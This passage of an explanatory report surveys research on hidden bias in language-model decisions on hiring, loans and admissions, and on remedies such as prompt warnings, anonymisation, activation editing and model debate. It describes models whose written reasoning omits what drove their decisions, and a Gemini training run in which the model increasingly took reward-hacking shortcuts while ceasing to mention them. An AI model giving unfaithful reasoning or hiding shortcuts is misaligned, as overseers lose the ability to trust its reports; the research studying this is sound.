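Two of the five qualities that gained most, clear presentation and a paper's place in the literature, weren't hidden, because about half of the reviews mentioned them. If clear presentation strongly affected the scores, reviewers who praised it should have given higher scores than those who criticised it. The regression found no such link (a coefficient of −0.006), and no statistically significant link for a paper's place in the literature. Reviewers mentioned the other three qualities too rarely for us to learn much from the regression.

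Models from DeepSeek, Google and Mistral showed the same pattern as OpenAI's, so it is less likely to be an accident of one model, but the models learned from similar text and may share a bias toward interdisciplinary stories. The study shows that a model's description of good papers differs from what it picks out when it compares them. This makes a hidden norm among the reviewers plausible, but confirming one would take an experiment. For example, an editor could add a paragraph on links with psychology to some copies of a paper, leave the proofs unchanged, and give each reviewer one version at random. If the new paragraph raised the scores while the comments still discussed only the proofs, the reviewers' stated reasons would be unfaithful.

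### Testing whether a reason is faithful

Such an experiment is slow with people and quick with models. The researcher runs a paired audit, picks out the pairs in which the decision changes, and checks whether the written reasoning mentions the factor that differed. (Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer.)

Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early test of this question in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They showed models example questions in which the correct option was always the first. The models tended to pick the first option on the next question too, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern and gave other reasons for the answer.

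A later version of the test includes a hint about the answer in the question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, its reasoning should acknowledge the hint. Anthropic researchers (Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hint only 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test and got 74.8% for the same model.

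The new study gives three likely reasons for the difference: its hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and the model that graded the reasoning accepted a wider range of remarks as an acknowledgement. A faithfulness rate therefore depends heavily on the test and is hard to interpret without the details. Even by the more generous count, about a quarter of the answers influenced by a hint didn't acknowledge it.

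*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. It hypothesizes that rewarding models for correct answers, checked by fixed rules, may encourage faithful reasoning.

Hints are a convenient test because everyone agrees that a planted answer shouldn't affect the model's decision. In decisions about people, the factor that affects the decision is usually part of the case itself, such as a name, a hobby or a way of writing, and an auditor may not think to test it.

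### Biases that models leave out of their reasoning

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such factors. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. A separate model read 30 cases from each set and listed factors that might affect the decision. For each factor, it then wrote two versions of each case, one with the factor and one without. Another model discarded factors whose two versions also differed in other ways.

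For each remaining factor, the researchers measured

effect = approval rate with the factor − approval rate without it

mention rate = changed pairs whose reasoning cites the factor / all changed pairs

where a changed pair is one in which the two versions got different decisions. They reported an unmentioned bias if the effect was statistically significant and the mention rate was at most 30%. Here are some of the largest:

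| Decision | Model | Version it favoured | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | Claude Sonnet 4 | Female applicant | 5.1 |
| Job interview | QwQ-32B | Spanish speaker | 4.0 |
| Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | Ethnic minority applicant | 6.0 |
| Loan | Gemma 3 27B | More proficient in English | 4.8 |
| Loan | Gemma 3 27B | Application in a formal tone | 4.4 |
| University place | QwQ-32B | Female applicant | 6.0 |
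| University place | Gemma 3 12B | Minority-sounding name | 5.8 |

Every unmentioned gender bias favoured women, and every unmentioned racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities. Gao and colleagues found the same direction of bias for most recent models in hiring. However, the hiring test covered only software engineering jobs, so it can't show whether the same models would favour women applying to be nurses.

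Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect, whether or not it is unfair. An interviewer might reasonably value Spanish even though the job description didn't ask for it. A lender's preference for a formal tone is harder to defend, because it could penalise people for how they learned to write, as the models in the dialect experiments did. Models may also leave out a legitimate factor because it seems too obvious to mention.

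### One debt ratio, two opposite arguments

In the study's main example, Claude Sonnet 4 judged two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude rejected one version, saying the applicant's debts were too high for their income. It approved the other, arguing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Claude didn't cite religion as a factor in its reasoning for either decision.

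Each argument would look sensible to a bank manager who read only that one. People in the *Constructed Criteria* experiments justified their choices in much the same way.

Across all 2,500 applications, Claude approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed. But some decisions change by chance. When an application is borderline, almost any extra sentence may change the decision, and reasoning that doesn't mention religion is then faithful.

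The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often this happened. Let *b* be the number of changed pairs that favoured the minority religion and *c* the number that favoured the majority one. An effect of 3.7 points over 2,500 pairs means that *b* − *c* is about 92. The reported p-value corresponds to a value of about 24 in McNemar's test, so

b + c ≈ 92² / 24 ≈ 350

which gives about 221 changes in one direction and 129 in the other. If the 129 were close calls tipped by chance, about 129 of the 221 probably were too. Religion would then have decided only about 92 of the 350 changed pairs, or 26%.

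On that assumption, a fully faithful model would cite religion in about 26% of changed pairs, and would still be flagged for falling below the study's 30% threshold. Claude's rate of 12.4% is about half of that 26%, so Claude would have failed to cite religion in at least half of the decisions that religion changed. The bias and the omission both seem real, but the mention rate makes the omission look larger than it is.

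The estimate also shows why an auditor can't tell whether religion affected the decision on a particular applicant by running each version once. The auditor has to run both versions many times and compare the approval rates.

To check their method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. The method found 85% of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones.

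### When a model does mention race

Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographic traits far more often than the other models. GPT-4.1 cited one race-related factor in 6% of its ordinary answers, while Grok cited it in 67.5%. In one case Grok wrote that an applicant called Shanice was probably from an underrepresented minority, judging by her name. In university admissions it sometimes counted a minority background as an advantage, and in lending it described demographic traits as irrelevant.

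Most of the biases found in other models therefore didn't count as unmentioned biases in Grok, because either Grok mentioned the factor or the effect wasn't significant. Mentioning the factor doesn't remove the bias, as Arcuschin and colleagues point out, but it gives an auditor something to investigate.

Under their definition, a model that dismisses race as "not a factor" has mentioned it. If race nevertheless changed the decision, that denial is a worse explanation than silence, yet the method would remove the case from its list of unmentioned biases. Checking denials would require a separate category for factors that a model says it ignored.

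The study also provides evidence against the idea that training a model to reason makes it more faithful. On the loan task, it compared QwQ-32B with a related model without the same reasoning training. The two cited almost the same share of the candidate factors (97.0% and 97.2%) and had the same number of unmentioned biases. This conflicts with the more encouraging result on hints, but it comes from one pair of models and one task. A planted hint may also be easier to recognise as an influence than an applicant's religion.

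### Does biased reasoning go with biased answers?

In the examples so far, the reasoning looked fair but the decision was not. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how often bias appears in both the reasoning and the decision. They used a standard set of 58,492 questions about 11 kinds of bias. A typical question, like the one GPT-4 answered about two unemployed people, asks which of two people is to blame for something. Only some versions give enough information to answer.

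Five small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, answered the questions and wrote out their reasoning, which a larger model, Llama 3 70B, labelled as biased or unbiased. Biased reasoning and biased answers usually occurred together, but the correlation was below 0.6 for every model and every kind of bias. For age, nationality and social class, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. Even at 0.56, one measure accounts for only about 31% of the variation in the other (0.56²).

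The true link may be stronger, because the labels for both the reasoning and the answers were crude, and labeling errors generally weaken a correlation. Llama 3 70B will have misjudged some of the reasoning, and the researchers counted every wrong answer as biased. An overcautious model that answered "not enough information" when the text clearly named the culprit got the same label as one that blamed someone because of their race.

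A model's reasoning can affect its answer even when the two agree only weakly. When Rajwal and colleagues inserted unbiased reasoning into the prompt, all five models gave fairer answers, and when they inserted biased reasoning, the answers generally got worse. But the reasoning can still leave out other things that affected the answer, so an auditor who reads only the reasoning will catch some biased decisions and miss others.

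The opposite mismatch is also possible, because fair decisions can come with unfair reasons. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get the loan, so an audit of outcomes finds nothing wrong. But the explanation for one stresses her debts, while the explanation for the other praises his income. They propose that a fair system should satisfy

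P(explanation | relevant facts, group A) = P(explanation | relevant facts, group B)

which means that people with the same relevant facts should be equally likely to get any given explanation, whatever their group. An applicant who hears only about her debts may decide not to apply for a larger loan, even though the bank would have approved it.

Meeting this condition wouldn't prove that the decisions were fair, because a system could give everyone the same false explanation. Popoola and Sheppard cite work on "fairwashing", in which a company builds a second, respectable-looking model to explain the first model's decisions. They argue that explanations produced after a decision cannot certify that the process behind it was fair.

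### When training penalises the reasoning

An accident at Google suggests what could go wrong if developers try to remove prejudice from a model's reasoning by penalising it during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program that recognises the test questions instead of solving the problem.

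Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

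Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and shortcuts increased by 26%, as their signs did.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

The unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while the mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave shortcuts unmentioned.

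Training made unmentioned shortcuts more common because a solution that used a shortcut still earned points, and it lost fewer points when the model's reasoning didn't mention the shortcut. This explains the result without assuming that the model intended to deceive.

The same thing could happen to a hiring model that is penalized during training whenever its reasoning mentions an applicant's gender. The model could learn to stop mentioning gender while still favoring one gender. This would resemble the gap between overt and covert attitudes that Hofmann and colleagues found for dialect.

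Google's run doesn't show that this happens with social bias. It was a small run outside the development of any product, and it had one comparison run. Shortcuts also differ from prejudice because a shortcut earns points and a preference for men usually doesn't, so training would put less pressure on a hiring model to keep its preference while it stopped mentioning it. But a penalty on wording would remove the preference only if the words helped cause it. The experiment with inserted reasoning suggests that they sometimes do, so training a model to write fairer reasoning might make some of its decisions fairer.

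Researchers could settle whether penalizing biased wording also makes decisions less biased by training two copies of a hiring model, one with the penalty and one without, and running the same paired audit on both. Until someone does that, auditors should not assume that a model that has learned to sound unbiased is unbiased, since the training may have changed only the wording they read.

### Why "fit" protects a false reason

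In the Google case, researchers could find the unmentioned shortcuts because the solutions contained signs of them. A decision about who fits a job leaves no such trace. Suppose two qualified applicants differ in five ways that matter to a recruiter, and each is equally likely to be ahead on any of them, independently of the others. Whichever applicant the model picks has a 97% chance of being ahead on at least one, the same as the chance of getting at least one head in five coin tosses. The model can therefore almost always cite a true fact in support of its choice, even if it chose because of the applicant's name.

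Such a reason also doesn't commit the model to applying the same standard in other cases. Suppose the model gives too little experience with clients as its reason for leaving Maria off the architecture firm's shortlist, but three of the six people on the list have even less. The model can then cite their other strengths, and without a written list of what counts and how much, nobody can prove that explanation wrong from the shortlist alone.

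Claude's two arguments about the same debt were both acceptable because the bank had given only a general instruction to judge the application. If the bank had set a fixed limit on debt relative to income, at least one of the two decisions would have broken it. Without such a limit, it took thousands of paired applications to show that religion affected the outcome. A rejected applicant has only one decision and one explanation, and usually has no access to the model to run the same comparison.

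Institutions are in a better position because they have records of many decisions. Bao and colleagues suggest using models to articulate the hidden criteria in hiring, such as a sense that someone comes from the wrong sort of company. A firm could run their search on its past shortlists and might find that "fit" had often meant playing lacrosse. It would then need to change that detail in otherwise identical CVs to check whether it affected decisions, since the search alone might reveal only the model's own ideas about fit.

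One objection is that publishing such criteria would help applicants game them, for example by taking up lacrosse. Bao and colleagues reply that people from privileged backgrounds already know the hidden criteria, so secrecy mainly disadvantages everyone else. They also argue that if applicants can satisfy a criterion just by mentioning a sport, the institution should change the criterion.

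## Which changes to prompts, inputs and models reduce the bias?

A firm whose shortlisting model favours lacrosse players, or people with certain names, can try to correct the bias in several ways. Adding a sentence to the prompt takes almost no effort. Changing the model's inputs or the judgement it is asked to make takes more work, and most firms don't have the access they would need to change the model itself.

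### Telling the model not to discriminate

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Anthropic's Claude 2.0 to make 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan. Each prompt was a paragraph about a person, followed by a question to which "yes" was the favourable answer. They varied the person's age, gender and race to produce 9,450 prompts.

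The researchers measured how these traits changed the log odds of a "yes":

log odds = ln( P(yes) / P(no) )

Log odds of 0 mean an even chance of a "yes", and higher numbers mean a "yes" is more likely. A group's discrimination score is its log odds minus those of a 60-year-old white man in the same situation. When the prompts stated the traits outright, Claude favoured women and people who weren't white, and disfavoured people over 60.

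The researchers then added instructions, such as telling the model that discrimination is illegal or that it should ignore demographic information. The most successful ones cut the score to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance of a "yes" into about 54%. The new decisions correlated with the old ones at about 0.92, so the model still ranked the cases in much the same way. But a high correlation doesn't rule out that the model became more lenient with everyone, because raising every answer by the same amount would leave the correlation perfect.

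Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, looked for changes that reduce the bias. They rebuilt 65 of the scenarios and added a blind version of each, which left out race and gender and called the person "they". The table shows how far, on average, the models' answers were from their answers to the blind versions, in log odds.

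| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a cleaned copy shown below the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions mostly reduced the average differences between groups, but every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. Suppose a model's blind answer is 0, and it gives +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. If an instruction moves both answers to +3, the gender gap disappears, but each answer is now 3 units from the blind answer instead of 1. Some biases also reversed. On a scholarship application, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67, but when asked to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender, it favoured women by 1.95.

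These distances don't show how many decisions changed. A very confident model's log odds of answering "yes" can fall from 10 to 6 while the probability stays above 99%.

### When the prompt describes a real company

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt looks more like one an employer would write. They changed the names and pronouns on 111 real CVs from people in information technology to suggest Black or white men or women, then asked models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination, which ranged from a brief legal reminder to several paragraphs on fairness. One warned against favouring disadvantaged groups as well as harming them.

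The warnings kept the gaps close to zero when nothing else was in the prompt. The researchers then added the name of a company, such as Meta or General Motors, and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also included an instruction to accept only applicants in roughly the top 10%.

With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Averaged over the four warnings, the largest gap in any test was about 12 points. The gaps always favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, as they did for most recent models in Gao and colleagues' audit.

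The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gap, but deleting it made little difference. Asking GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for a sentence or two of reasoning before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the researchers added the top-10% instruction.

The models' reasoning never mentioned race or gender. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet evaluated the same CV, which showed a military background, under two names. It recommended interviewing Tamika Williams because her skills would transfer from government work, and rejected Todd Baker partly because his experience was mostly in government.

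The simple test may have masked bias because the four open models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants, which left little room to favour anyone. In the realistic test they accepted 40% to 83%, so there were probably more borderline applicants whose names could change the decision. The company's description may therefore matter mainly because it makes the models more selective. Either way, the realistic test is the better guide for employers who reject many of their applicants.

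### Hiding who the applicant is

Removing a name from the input prevents a model from reacting to it. Christian and Mazor let models withhold information by sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves that saw only what they sent. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the copy 24% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B used it 30%. GPT-4.1's messages to the copy never stated the person's race or gender, but a third revealed the gender through words such as "he" or "she".

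When the researchers properly removed the details and gave each model the answer from a copy of itself that hadn't seen them, both models nearly always adopted that answer, and no significant bias between groups remained. This method takes an extra request for every case. A firm that removes the details beforehand needs only one request, but it won't see whether the model would have given a different answer with the details included.

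It is harder to know what to remove from a CV, because models can infer ethnicity and gender from details other than names. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) had a model write 100 CVs without names for real job adverts in Singapore. They then made 4,000 versions by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a gender and one of four ethnicities. Models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 at identifying ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 at identifying gender, where 1 is perfect.

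Ethnicity was easy to infer from languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.13 for ethnicity without any of the added details and about 0.97 with languages alone. Inferring gender took several weaker clues. The model scored 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. Human volunteers who saw all the details did about as well, so anonymised CVs of this kind wouldn't have hidden ethnicity or gender from a human recruiter either.

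The details also affected outcomes. Tan and colleagues had 18 models score the CVs from 1 to 100 and counted how often each group included a top-scoring CV for a job. The highest and lowest group rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average. Chinese and Caucasian men tended to do well, while Malay and Indian women tended to do badly. The models largely agreed on the order of the groups, which suggests that the gap wasn't only due to chance, although chance alone would produce some gap among eight groups. Asking for a brief explanation before the score didn't reliably reduce the bias.

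An employer could delete languages from a CV as easily as the name. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested what clues would remain by giving 620 CVs for Australian jobs the same language entry and varying only the text about interests and community activities. Nine open models still identified the intended background 76% of the time. They were always right when the clues were obvious, and right between 9% and 69% of the time when the clues were faint.

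Yet these clues hardly affected the scores. Chen and Xiao estimated that any shared effect of ethnic background was below 0.13 points out of 100. An average effect that small could still mean that 13 applicants in 100 each lost a whole point, which would matter if only top scorers made the shortlist. Tan and colleagues counted only top scores, so their measure would exaggerate differences of this size. The two studies also used different models and countries, and only Tan and colleagues varied the language.

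An employer who tests anonymised CVs only by forcing a model to choose between two applicants could wrongly conclude that removing the names has failed. When models had to choose between pairs of Chen and Xiao's CVs, the selection rate for one group was 0.39 of the comparison group's, below the four-fifths threshold. But the models overwhelmingly chose whichever CV came first, and when ties were allowed, seven of the nine declared a tie at least 94% of the time, though ties can hide a weak preference.

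An applicant's university affiliation can also reveal race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the real CVs in their study and added membership of a university's alumni network. When the prompt included details about Meta, models favoured applicants linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory.

Each deletion also removes evidence about the applicant. Volunteering on a telephone helpline may suggest the applicant's gender, but it also suggests that they can calm an angry client. At the architecture firm, Maria's four years of caring for a parent would suggest that she is a woman even if her name were removed. Deleting the gap would remove that clue along with information the firm may consider relevant.

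Names should be removed from either every CV or none. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models scored the same CVs lower with names than without them, while others scored them higher.

### Replacing "fit" with a scoring guide

The firm can ask the model a narrower question instead of hiding information. It might replace "a good fit with our team" with a guide that gives up to four points for bookkeeping, three for work with clients and three for continuous employment. It could also show the model past applications with the scores they should have received.

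The best evidence that committing to criteria in advance reduces bias comes from *Constructed Criteria*, where people stopped discriminating once they had to do this. The evidence for models is indirect. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav (2026) varied the writing style of students' answers without changing whether the content was correct. Style significantly affected the grades that two open models gave essays, with effects from 0.64 to 4.25 standard deviations, despite an instruction in the prompt not to be biased. Most of the effects weren't significant in mathematics and programming, where correctness is much easier to define.

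This is consistent with the idea that clear criteria leave less room for irrelevant preferences. But essays and programs differ in many other ways, and some essays are legitimately marked partly on style. A firm also can't make "fit" as clear-cut as mathematics by writing a list of criteria.

Scoring guides help models grade accurately. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), a study of a bioinformatics course, got the best results when models had both a guide and worked examples. Models given only the examples graded too generously. The study measured accuracy, not differences between groups of students.

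Other results suggest that written criteria don't remove bias by themselves. *FAIRE* (2025) had models score CVs on several dimensions separately and still found differences by race and gender. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring guides for models, the order of the criteria and small changes in wording can alter the verdict. The survey also describes evidence that models favour answers from their own family even under objective criteria, which could affect applicants who write their CVs with a model's help.

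None of these studies compared the gaps between groups with and without a guide when the same model made decisions about the same people. That comparison would take fairly little work, because a researcher could reuse the CVs from an existing paired audit.

A guide turns an unwritten norm into something close to a rule, with the advantages and drawbacks that Kaplow described. It also builds in the preferences of whoever writes it. Under the guide above, Maria loses points for her career gap, and so would Mark, so a paired audit of names would not detect that the guide penalises carers.

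Worked examples have the same problem, but it is harder to see. If the firm's past favourites were all friends of its young staff, a model that learns from those examples will favour similar applicants. With a written criterion, applicants can at least see what the firm counted and object to it.

### Editing the model's activations

All these remedies leave the model itself unchanged. Karvonen and Marks also tried changing how it processes information about race and gender. As a model reads, each layer of its network represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Such a list can be treated as a point in space, and a concept such as gender often corresponds roughly to a direction in that space. The method for race works as follows, and gender works the same way:

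1. Run the model on prompts about Black people and on prompts about white people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other to find the direction in which the groups differ, and scale it to a length of 1. Call this direction **u**.
3. Measure how far along **u** each group's average lies, and call the midpoint *b*.
4. Whenever the model reads a new case, move its activations **v** along **u** until they reach the midpoint:

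**v′** = **v** − (**v** · **u** − b) **u**

For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers. One group's average is (7, 9) and the other's is (1, 1). The difference is (6, 8), which has length 10, so **u** is (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 11.4 and 1.4 along this direction, so *b* is 6.4.

The same CV might give (6, 6) under one name and (3, 2) under another. The first point lies at 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 6 = 8.4, which is 2 beyond the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (4.8, 4.4). The second lies at 3.4, which is 3 short of the midpoint, so the edit adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) and also gives (4.8, 4.4). The model can no longer distinguish the two names, but the edit preserves whatever the activations represent in perpendicular directions.

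Real activations have thousands of numbers, and a name also affects them in directions that the edit doesn't change, so some difference usually remains. Karvonen and Marks also adjusted for how much each number normally varies, and applied the edit in every layer.

Karvonen and Marks found the directions using Tamkin and colleagues' invented scenarios, then tested the edit on the real CVs with company details. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. The edit also greatly reduced the bias linked to universities, although no information about universities was used to find the directions. According to Karvonen and Marks, an earlier method by Nguyen and Tan removed only about half the bias and worked poorly when the prompts changed.

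The table shows the edit's side effects on four open models. The last column is the change in score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Applicants accepted before the edit | Accepted after | Change in knowledge score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.71 |

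The edit raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate by 13.5 points, more than the correction of bias alone can explain. If two equally large groups differ by 12 points, raising the lower group to the level of the higher one increases the average by only 6. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but the edit must also have made the model more lenient overall. An employer would therefore need to reset its threshold afterwards.

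The method also requires access to the model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could use it on open models but not on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, where they had found the same bias. Only the developers of those models could apply it to them.

### What remains inside when decisions look fair

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) examined the activations of a model that had passed a paired audit. They gave 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications to Gemma-3 12B. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. The model approved 27.3% of applications with white names and 27.1% with Black names. The two applications got different decisions in only 22 pairs.

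Inside the model, however, the difference between the two groups' average activations grew through most of the network and almost vanished in the last layer. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers added multiples of it to the model's activations for individual applications. Shifting 32 approved applications with white names towards the Black average in the middle layers turned nearly all the approvals into refusals, but shifting refused applications with Black names towards the white average rarely produced approvals. Adding the difference between two sets of names from the same racial group had much less effect.

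The model therefore retained information about race that can change its decisions, but it may not do so in ordinary use. The strongest pushes were 40 times the average difference between the groups, far more than a change of name would produce. The same-race comparison is also imperfect, because the same-race differences were smaller and multiplying them by the same number gave a weaker push.

Other models behaved differently. In Qwen2.5-14B, approvals for applicants with Black names were the easiest to reverse, and in Llama-3.1-8B the pushes didn't reliably change decisions.

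Karvonen and Marks also tested Gemma-3 12B, but their realistic prompts don't seem to have made this hidden bias affect its decisions. Those prompts made the model favour Black applicants, whereas pushing applications towards the Black average led to refusals. One study concerned jobs and the other mortgages, so both results may be right, but the hidden difference evidently doesn't predict whom a model will favour elsewhere. This is a reason to repeat an audit whenever the prompt or the task changes.

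### Training models to be fair

Developers can also change a model permanently through fine-tuning, which adjusts its network with further examples. One approach shows the model matched pairs of cases and penalises different answers:

penalty = error on the task + λ × (score under name A − score under name B)²

λ sets how much equal treatment matters compared with doing the task well. If λ is very large, the model can keep the penalty low by giving everyone nearly the same score, which is fair but useless for choosing six people out of eleven. The training also covers only the traits in the pairs.

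Training can also overcorrect. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that Claude may have generalised too far from examples meant to counter racism and sexism, and started to favour the groups those examples protected. The reversal of hiring bias described earlier is suspected to have the same cause. The formula above penalises a gap in either direction, but examples that only discourage harm to one group do not discourage favouring that group.

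The effects of training may not last. Tripathy and Buckmann cite evidence that fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose can remove its safeguards. A firm that adapts a model to its own documents can't assume that the developer's fairness tests still apply.

### Letting models argue with each other

Another proposal is to leave each model as it is and have several decide together. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran 600 debates about hospital triage using two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. In each debate, two agents negotiated for three rounds over how to divide beds, ventilators, drugs and nursing time among eight patients. One agent followed an ethical principle and had reference texts about it. The other was either neutral or instructed to put some demographic groups ahead of medical need.

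The researchers measured, among other things, the share of needs met for the worst-off patient. Each agent submitted its own final allocation.

| Principle given to the aligned agent | Aligned agent, facing a neutral one | Neutral agent | Aligned agent, facing a biased one | Biased agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off patient most | 0.668 | 0.371 | 0.593 | 0.061 |
| Share equally | 0.673 | 0.573 | 0.615 | 0.283 |
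| Give priority to disadvantaged people | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.711 | 0.503 |

Chaki and colleagues conclude that the aligned agents moderated the bias without eliminating it. The biased agent's score varied from 0.061 to 0.503 depending on the principle its opponent argued for, so the debate probably influenced it. But even its best score was well below a neutral agent's in the same position. The aligned agents also scored lower against a biased opponent, so the influence seems to have gone both ways.

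The measure counts a need as met if the patient gets any amount of the resource, so a few minutes of nursing could count as much as a full week. The biased agent was also following instructions to discriminate. An agent with an intrinsic bias might be easier to persuade because nobody told it to hold its position, or harder because the other agent would find its bias harder to notice.

In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) studied groups whose members had no such orders. They formed 20 groups of three models and had them predict people's incomes or whether borrowers would default. Both tasks have recorded answers, so the researchers could measure bias as the difference in accuracy between predictions for men and for women. Discussion usually reduced this gap slightly, by a median of 3% of its size for income and 8% for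 credit. On some measures, however, bias grew as much as tenfold.

The biases of the individual models didn't predict the bias of the group. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo had gaps between 0.108 and 0.115 alone, but 0.133 or more together. Another group had a smaller gap than any of its members. Some of this may be noise, because the income test covered only 488 people and a few changed answers could move a gap by that much. The tenfold increases would also be small in absolute terms if the original gap was close to zero. Even so, a firm that combines several models has to audit the combination.

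### Which remedies faced a realistic test?

Many remedies appear to work on the test that revealed the bias, partly because researchers chose or adjusted them with that test in mind. The table lists the most realistic test of each remedy in these studies.

| Remedy | Most realistic test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions against discrimination | Real CVs with company details | Gaps of up to about 12 points |
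| Removing names | Real CVs with company details | Models still favoured applicants linked to historically Black institutions |
| Consulting a blind copy | The kind of short scenario that revealed the bias | No significant group bias |
| Written criteria | Student work and CV scoring | No direct comparison of group gaps with and without a guide |
| Editing activations | Real CVs with company details | Gaps below 2.5 points |
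| Debate between models | Simulated triage and public data sets | Partial or unpredictable |

The evidence is strongest for editing activations, because the researchers found the directions to edit in one set of cases and tested them on another. But they tested only jobs in information technology, gave the models no detailed job descriptions, and compared only Black with white applicants and men with women. None of these experiments followed real applicants through a hiring process.

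Most of these remedies also require someone to name the trait in advance. To edit out a bias against lacrosse players, a firm would first have to suspect it and collect examples that mention lacrosse and examples that don't.

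## Do human review and legal duties catch what remains?

A firm that can't remove a bias from its model may hope that a human reviewer will catch it. Most employers still involve a person. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The paper then tests how much protection a reviewer offers.

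### Shortlisting with a biased adviser

The experiment involved 528 adults in the United States and 16 occupations, half well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the CVs were about equally good, two from White men and two from Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was written for a different job, so an attentive participant should not have picked it. Names and membership of student or heritage associations signalled each man's race.

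Participants worked alone in the first round. In the other three rounds, they also saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. Neutral recommendations included one man from each group. Moderately biased recommendations favoured or disfavoured White men as often as three real CV-ranking models favoured them. Severely biased recommendations included both men from one group and neither from the other.

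Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two men from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often they chose two White men for the well-paid jobs.

| Advice | How often the advice favoured White men | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate, for White men | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate, against White men | 26% | 25% |
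| Severe, for White men | 100% | 90% |
| Severe, against White men | 0% | 9% |

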